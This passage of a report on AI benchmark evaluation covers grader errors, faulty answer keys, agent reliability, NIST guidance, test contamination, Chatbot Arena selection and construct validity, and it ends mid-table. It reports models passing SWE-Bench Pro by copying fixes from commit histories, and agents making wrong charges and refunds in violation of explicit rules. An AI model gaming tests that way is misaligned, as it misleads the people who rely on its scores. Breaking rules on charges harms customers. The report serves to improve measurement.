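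A tester can also use the human marks to correct the score, with a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader model marks another 2,000 replies and accepts 92%. In the adviser's sample, the grader's acceptance rate was 6 points higher than the adviser's, so the corrected score is 86%. Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for the adviser's 200 marks alone. The 2,000 automatic marks add very little precision because too many of the grader's marks differ from the adviser's. The same number of marks from a better grader would add much more.

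### Mistakes in the answer key

Answer keys also contain mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions have an error, such as a wrong key, unclear wording or several correct options. The rate varied greatly by subject, and 57% of the virology questions checked had a problem.

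Answer keys for hard questions are especially prone to errors, because fewer people can check them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. The exam's makers put the figure at about 18% after their own review.

The exam admitted only questions that leading models failed. This filter probably contributed to the number of wrong answer keys, because a model almost always "fails" a question with a wrong key. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models fail one in five of the rest. Of 1,000 submissions, 30 questions with wrong keys and 194 sound ones pass the filter, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 13% before reviewers see the questions.

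How much harm a faulty key does depends on how good the models are. The next table shows a 1,000-question test with 50 wrong answers in the key. It assumes that the model does as well on those 50 questions as on the rest and never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 525 | 25 | 5% |
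| 80% | 76.0% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 49 | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

At 50% true accuracy, the faulty key lowers the model's score by 2.5 points and nearly all the recorded failures are real, but at 98% most of them come from errors in the key. If a new model then halves the true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured error rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6.0%, which makes a major improvement look trivial. No model can score above 95% on this test without repeating the key's mistakes, so a higher score may mean that the model has memorised the key.

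On a small test, a few mistakes in the answer key can change the score noticeably. Suppose a model attempts 50 difficult physics calculations and graders mark four of its answers wrong. They then recheck the four and find that three were right and the human solutions were mistaken. Each correction adds two points, so the score rises from 92% to 98%.

Re-examining only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, because wrong answers that match a faulty key go unnoticed. A fair audit also checks a random sample of the answers marked right. As models overtake the people who write the questions, testers will probably need to treat every disagreement between a strong model and the key as an open question.

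### The same task five times

Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers may vary from run to run, partly because the host's computers process requests in batches whose composition changes. Inconsistent answers from a chatbot may be a nuisance, but an agent that books flights or issues refunds can do real damage even if it fails in only one run in ten.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton studied the problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and Princeton University's comment to NIST summarises the results. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. "Reliability" here has its engineering meaning, that a system performs as required without failure, which is broader than the repeatability of a test score. The researchers borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields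 and divided reliability into four parts, which they measured with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same outcome on every run, by similar steps and at a similar cost?
- Robustness: does it still work when a tool fails, the data format changes or someone rewords the request?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence show which tasks it will get right?
- Safety: how often does it break explicit rules, and how serious are the consequences?

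Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of the first three parts improved only marginally. Some models were more accurate than their predecessors but less consistent. Most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for all the models.

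Consistency determines what a company can do about an agent's failures. If an agent with 70% accuracy always fails the same 30% of tasks, the company can give those tasks to its staff. If it has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task, any task could fail, so the company has to check them all. The Princeton researchers therefore argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for a system that acts alone.

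The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. They also describe reliability as independent of capability, which cannot be true when accuracy is near 100%. A model that gets 99% of tasks right on average must be consistent, because it has few failures that could vary between runs. Models released in 2026 are much more accurate, so their consistency on the same tasks has probably improved, but they are not necessarily more robust, and their rare failures are not necessarily less severe.

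Faulty answer keys also distort these results. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost all the agents.

### What NIST and the international network recommend

NIST addressed these problems in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. In July the international network still cited the January draft. NIST has since begun a separate document on how far AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*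 (2026) numbers that draft SP 2400-801, which belongs to a different series.

AI 800-2 covers three stages: choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guide builds on it and adds detail for independent testers. Much of the advice in the two documents amounts to this procedure:

1. State the purpose of the test and define the ability it should measure before running anything.
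2. Write down the protocol, meaning the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rules, and record every later change with the reason for it.
3. Start with small runs and read the transcripts, especially of failures, to catch bugs and misunderstood instructions.
4. Check a grader model against human marks on a representative sample.
5. Run each question several times and report the uncertainty.
6. Keep the full logs of both the tested model and the grader, and record the model version, host, code version and settings.

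A tester who followed these steps would catch most of the problems in this section, though not a wrong answer key. The International Network advises testers to inspect questions by hand where possible, but a tester who isn't a virologist will not notice that a virology answer is wrong.

The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out how to build a benchmark and interpret the results, and for agents it mostly refers testers to other documents. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, the network will work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

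### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each model?

Suppose models A and B take the same test twice. With a standard prompt, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. With a prompt tuned for each model, A scores 82% and B scores 85%. Anyone ranking them must decide which pair of scores to use.

No prompt is neutral, so identical conditions are less fair than they seem, though other testers can repeat them easily. A standard prompt may suit A because its writer developed it on A or a similar model, and B's 70% would then partly reflect the prompt's poor fit. Tuning the prompt for each model shows what each can do, but the result depends on how much work the tester puts in, and a developer has an incentive to work harder on its own model than on a rival's.

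The International Network says testers should always mark replies by the same criteria and with the same grader, but how far they standardise the prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. An employer whose staff will type ordinary questions learns more from the standard prompt, while a company whose engineers will spend weeks on the prompt learns more from the tuned one. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to measure the model's best performance, because attackers will tune their prompts too.

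When a test has to serve many readers, it is probably best to publish both scores and give each model the same tuning budget, such as 50 trial prompts on the same tuning questions. This prevents the most obvious abuse, though it doesn't make the comparison perfectly fair.

### Objections to the NIST draft

The Princeton University researchers supported the draft's structure but wanted NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. They thought repeated runs should be a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also asked for tests with reworded prompts and simulated faults, and for reports on the worst outcomes as well as the average. Cost is the obstacle, because five runs with each of five wordings would make a test 25 times as expensive, and many independent testers have small budgets. A small sample of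 tasks would often be enough to show whether an agent is erratic, and the tester could then decide whether to pay for more testing.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights organisations criticised the draft for giving too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The alliance had used the draft's methods to test whether language models that recommend homes steered buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the tester chooses what to measure, and that a tester can follow every later step correctly and still miss the harm. The organisations want NIST to recommend separate results for protected groups and extra requirements in fields such as housing, lending and employment.

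In the alliance's trial, people who checked the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed. The trial also showed that a company can withdraw the model a tester uses as a grader, which breaks the test and makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Testers who keep the old replies can at least have a replacement grader mark them again and measure how much the scores shift.

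The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raised the question of who will use benchmark results. Certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on them, and many have no technical training. An insurer who sees "92%" will not know to ask whether a model graded the answers, or how many attempts the tested model had. Readers without that training would need the prompt, the settings and the grader's error rate stated in plain language next to the score.

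## Leaked questions and tuning to the test

An insurer who knows the prompt, the settings and the grader's error rate can still misread a score of 92%. The questions may have been in the model's training data. The developer may have tried 30 versions and published only the best result. The model may also have passed some tasks by exploiting a gap in the scoring. Each problem raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, and each leaves different evidence.

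### How test questions reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where benchmark questions appear in code repositories, papers and forum discussions. The model learns to predict this text, so it may later reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Remembering only part of the material also helps. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, which improves the results even of students who don't memorise the answers.

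A developer can search for leaked questions by text overlap. A program cuts each test question into short runs of words, say 13 in a row, and looks for the same runs in the training data. The developer then deletes the matching documents. This search misses questions that someone has translated or reworded, so some developers also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Benchmark makers can help by adding a "canary string", a unique run of characters that marks a file for exclusion. But all these methods depend on the developer, because outsiders rarely have access to the training data.

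Outsiders can test for memorised details instead. They give the model the start of a question and check whether it continues word for word, or they measure the probability it assigns to the exact wording. A model that reproduces an obscure code comment down to the punctuation was almost certainly trained on it. But a model may also have been trained on text it can't reproduce, and even successful recall doesn't show how much the leak raised its score.

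Testers can also look for leakage by comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks. The study found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to the training data and those least similar. Leakage is probably not the only cause, since common types of problem are also likely to be easier. To rule out a difference in difficulty, a tester needs new questions as hard as the old ones.

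### GSM1k, a twin of a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new, matching set of problems called GSM1k to find out how much of this performance came from memorization.

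The Scale AI researchers showed human writers three GSM8K problems and asked for new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Nobody used a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check. After a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 remained.

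The team also checked that the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on it. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version. An 8-point gap is too large to be chance, because at 80% accuracy the margin of error for the difference between two tests of this size is about 3 points. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact wording also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only some of the drop.

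The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large gaps could reason to some extent. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

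### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

For models from 2025 and 2026, much of the evidence comes from programming tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and checks that the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and checks that the change broke nothing else.

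Many of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard measure of AI coding, and developers quoted it at nearly every major release.

By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

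- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests would accept only a solution with a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer could not have known.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

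These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for a strong model. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time.

Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from leakage. A model trained on the original fix may reproduce a name that the task description omits and a programmer could not guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which together are worth 6 points on this benchmark. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software used in the task.

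To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew the correct fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. A grader model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce fixes or exact task wording in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled the exact line numbers of a change. The audit proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it includes no estimate of how much this raised their scores.

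OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to Ganhotra. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI had already mentioned memorisation on Pro in a note to GPT-5.5's score in April, and Anthropic had done so for Claude Opus 4.7.

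No single benchmark has taken over. OpenAI and Anthropic now also report results on internal coding tests, and independent researchers keep publishing new benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 programming languages, written for the benchmark by working engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%.

### Picking the best of many versions

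A score can also be too high even when no question has leaked. Developers usually choose among several versions of a new model. If they choose by benchmark score, luck inflates the chosen version's score, as it does when a tester picks the best of ten prompts.

Suppose a developer has ten versions that are all equally good and would get 50% of similar questions right. On a test with 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points, so one version might score 48% and another 53%. The developer publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be too high by

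excess = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m

Here *m* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the mean, on average, in standard errors (1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27), and *ρ* is the correlation between the versions' scores. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which raises *ρ* and shrinks the differences between their scores that are due to chance.

| Versions tried | Average best score if the scores are unrelated | Average best score if ρ = 0.9 |
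|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 51.2% |
| 27 | 55.0% | 51.6% |

On 400 new questions, the winning version would score 50% again on average. A retest on fresh questions therefore shows how much of the original score was luck. Outsiders can't tell this from the published score alone, because they don't know how many versions the developer tried or how similar they were.

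Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work around this by calculating how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a model's published lead stopped being statistically significant. They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not significant even if its developer had tried only one version. Hidden selection could therefore change the conclusion for only three pairs, and one of those leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three or more versions. On that leaderboard, sampling error was a much bigger problem than selection.

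### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked language models since 2023. A visitor types any request, gets replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

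*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests. It found that some developers tested many versions in private, and that the Arena published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

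To measure the effect, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper describes the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

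The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. They also said the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. In their analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the same case and adds that some versions really are better than others, and that helping a developer find the best one is one purpose of a benchmark.

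The operators also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies, about 21 points either way, overlap. They do, but this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer can exploit chance differences. If the margins are 95% intervals, luck alone would raise the top score among ten identical copies by about 17 points on average, and among 27 copies by about 22. These gains are far below 100 points but large enough to pass several rivals. They would shrink once the released model had collected many new votes. The operators planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

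New votes cannot correct for tuning to the voters' tastes. A developer whose models appear often on the site sees more of its users' requests and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

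The researchers wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison also thought the unpublished scores were the central issue. He thought the Arena had skipped over this issue in its first public reply, even though those scores would show how well developers were really doing. Publishing them would also let readers correct for selection, with little burden on the site.

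### Passing without doing the task

A model can also copy answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A commit history records every change to a piece of software and can include the fix the task asks for. A model that copies this fix passes all the tests without showing that it could write the fix itself.

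Weak tests also raise scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited 100 random Pro tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required function. OpenAI's audits stressed tests that were too strict, which lower scores. The estimate that 30% of tasks are broken therefore does not show whether Pro's scores are too high or too low overall.

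Unlike leakage and selection, this kind of cheating usually leaves a trace in the logs. A tester can read the transcripts of successful runs, close any loopholes and repeat the test. Benchmark makers can also test their own graders for loopholes before publishing. Pigott checked that the correct solution to each task got full marks and that untouched code and a change with no effect got zero. Nearly half the tasks also came with lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions, which the grader had to score correctly. These checks catch only the tricks the makers think of, and a more capable model may find others.

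### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Zhang and colleagues modelled GSM1k on an earlier experiment with pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new pictures, but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same. Many people had expected the newer systems to have gained little real ability, because researchers had tuned their systems to the old test set for years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that tuning to the old test was not the main cause of the drop.

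Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses results like these to defend benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts much of the critics' case, including that competition encourages developers to game tests and that results often don't transfer to the real world. But a benchmark can rank systems correctly even if every score is wrong, and a researcher comparing two methods needs only the ranking. If harder pictures lower every system's score by about 12 points, for example, the best system still comes first.

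The argument depends on the errors being similar for all systems. This was plausible in the ImageNet era because researchers mostly trained on the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data and seldom disclose it. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models therefore differ in how much test-like material they were trained on, which threatens the ranking itself. This can happen even if the material doesn't include the test questions. Suppose that without practice exams, model A would get 70% on a law exam and model B 65%. If B's developer trains it on thousands of practice exams and this adds 10 points, B ranks first with 75%, although A would do better with the same practice.

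Hardt's research group has proposed training every model on the same practice material before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can do it only with models they can train further. It also measures how well a model performs after this extra training, while a customer usually wants to know how the product on sale performs.

The evidence on whether these problems change model rankings is mixed. In GSM1k, some model families lost up to 8% and others almost nothing, so two models with similar GSM8K scores could end up far apart on the new problems. Faulty tests seem to affect rankings less. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined SWE-Milestone, a programming benchmark in which 25 of 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or file path the model could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared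 with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores but left the ranking much the same.

The AI Act requires a provider to declare its system's level of accuracy, so a correct ranking is not enough. A hospital needs to know how many melanomas a detector will miss, and knowing that it misses fewer than its competitors is little help if all their scores are too high.

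### Private and regularly renewed questions

The simplest protection is to keep the questions secret. Pigott released 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks and held back the rest, and Humanity's Last Exam also kept a private set. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that developers don't normally train on such data, but they kept a few extra problems back in case the rest leaked. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selection if a developer can take the test repeatedly and see its score each time.

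Another option is to keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, collects problems along with their publication dates, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends. But when the problems change, a rise in scores from 60% to 65% may mean that the model improved or that the new problems were easier. The tester can check which by running old models on the new problems, as long as the old models are still available.

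New questions are also expensive. The GSM1k team discarded more than 40% of the problems it commissioned, even though they were only school arithmetic. For graduate-level science or large software projects, each question may take an expert hours or days. It is cheaper to write a question as a template and have a program fill in new numbers for every test. A model then cannot memorise the answer, but it may still have learned the method for that one type of problem. Qiu found with such templates that ten variants of a problem provide much less information than ten different problems.

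### NIST's sequestered tests

In sequestered testing, the developer sends the model to the tester, who runs it on secret data in a closed environment. Nobody outside sees the questions, so developers cannot train on them. NIST's face-recognition tests have long worked this way. In July 2026, NIST extended the idea with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026).

Participation is voluntary and has two tracks. Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how leading models perform on that data. A hospital, for example, might contribute scans that it could not legally publish. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material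 that is not classified.

The first three tasks combine images with text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of cases in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. It was the only model listed as of mid-August 2026. The evaluation period began that month.

| Task | Cases | Metric (lower is better) | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
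| Decide whether a measurement of a quantum device shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Decide whether software has correctly identified all the given variants in a stretch of human DNA | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

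The DNA result is worse than chance, since a coin toss would average an error rate of 0.5. The quantum result may be no better. If NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities and each image has one correct label, a program that always gave each option a one-third chance would score about 0.22. NIST called this an example model, and its main use so far is probably to show that the system works. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

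The programme will grow in four phases with no fixed dates. In the first, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it practises working with outside partners. In the second, it will add a small number of both and aim for more variety in tasks and methods. It will accept large numbers in the third phase and keep expanding the programme in the fourth. In its road map, NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tests, full automation and leading models from companies and universities. It promises a public leaderboard that names each model and reports the uncertainty of its score.

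AITE comes closer than most projects to the "benchmarking authority" that the EU's AI Act mentions. NIST does not sell models, and it can test on data that no public benchmark could use. AITE's weakness is that it depends on developers handing over a valuable product, which no law requires them to do. Makers of face-recognition software did so because buyers looked at the results, but a company with a leading language model may see less to gain.

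### What secrecy costs

Secret questions are hard to check. OpenAI and a critic on LessWrong could both audit SWE-Bench Pro because many of its tasks were public. The critic's post appeared one day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark and more than four months before the company changed its mind. If all the tasks had been private, users would have had to rely on the benchmark's makers to find and admit its faults.

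This problem is most severe in companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" when it released GPT-5.5. According to Ganhotra, the company revealed nothing about how it had built or checked the test and gave no results for other companies' models. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that covers the results of manual reviews, any unstated requirements, the checks for leakage and a second score on the cleanest tasks. The makers of a private test could publish most of this without revealing any questions, though readers would still have to trust that it was accurate.

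A public sample lets outsiders check the tasks for flaws. If 30 of 100 tasks were broken, a random sample of 24 would contain about seven of them, so even a small sample would expose a serious problem. The sample needs to be random, because a hand-picked one could leave out the worst tasks. Delayed publication is another compromise. It lets critics examine every question, but only after people have relied on the scores. Zhang and colleagues, for example, promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%.

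Whoever runs a sequestered test could instead give access to a few independent experts who agree to keep the questions secret. The experts could check a random sample of the labels and publish the error rate. AITE would benefit from such a review. Outsiders cannot see the DNA images or their labels, so they cannot tell whether the example model scored worse than a coin toss because of the model, the prompt or mistakes in the answer key.

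## Whether a test measures the ability it names

A test with secret questions and a flawless answer key may still not measure the ability it names. Suppose a model can answer every question on a "medical reasoning" test by recalling textbook facts. The scores would be accurate and repeatable, but they would measure how well the model recalls facts. The degree to which a test measures the ability it names is called construct validity, and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s.

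### Where the idea comes from

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. An employer can check a typing test by comparing applicants' scores with how fast they later type at work. A test of anxiety is harder to check because nobody can observe anxiety directly. Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman, who served on a subcommittee, first formulated the idea of construct validity for such cases. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then worked it out in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

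Their solution was to collect indirect evidence. A psychologist might predict that people with high anxiety scores will also score high on other anxiety tests and will improve after treatment, while their intelligence makes little difference. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* explains that Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of expected relationships a nomological network, after the Greek for "lawful". Results that match the predictions give the psychologist more reason to trust both the theory and the test, while results that don't match mean at least one of the two is wrong.

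Psychologists often neglect to validate their tests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological tests are. AI researchers can borrow the method, but they should not assume that a test is valid just because psychologists use it.

### Coverage and prediction

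Content evidence shows whether the questions cover all the important parts of an ability. The makers of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, describe it as a way to probe informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions but think its makers should explain how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. The questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, which could distort a measure of reasoning. To reduce arithmetic errors, GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Other testers may not, so Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates.

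Criterion evidence shows whether test scores correlate with an observable outcome that people care about. In the usual study, as Cronbach and Meehl describe it, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people and calculates the correlation. A researcher could run 20 models on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with images, and count how many patients each model diagnoses correctly from hospital files. A strong correlation would help a hospital choose a model, even if nobody could name the ability behind the scores.

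### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Comparing tests with one another gives two further kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that tests of the same construct give similar results, and discriminant evidence shows that tests of different constructs give results that differ more. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what each one's makers said it measured.

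For each pair of tests, the researchers calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They set aside four tests on which the models scored too much alike and four on which the results depended too heavily on answer format, leaving 48 tests.

Among tests with the same label, capability tests mostly agreed with each other, but safety tests often didn't. Correlations between two tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests or of detecting unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative. A model could therefore rank near the top on one bias test and near the bottom on another.

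The capability tests had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not refer to distinguishable abilities. The summarisation results were distinct. Tests of refusal and of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) ranked the models in largely opposite orders, which is consistent with the purpose of over-refusal tests, to detect models that are too cautious.

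The format of a test also influenced the rankings. The researchers classed the multiple-choice version of SGBench as a refusal test, but it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text answers. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared construct did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model marked the test, a shared construct no longer increased agreement, so two tests can produce similar rankings because the same kind of grader marks both.

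BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a benchmark can fail on discriminant evidence. One typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model, so buyers may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

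Weak correlations don't prove a test is bad. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs that need not correlate. Similarly, "bias" may cover several separate problems. Desai and colleagues found it hard to interpret disagreements between tests whose makers had not said precisely what they meant.

### Four levels, from an idea to a number

Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and colleagues propose a way to make those meanings explicit in *Position*, which argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face. They adapt a framework from political science with four levels. For "mathematical reasoning", the levels might look like this:

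| Level | Example |
|---|---|
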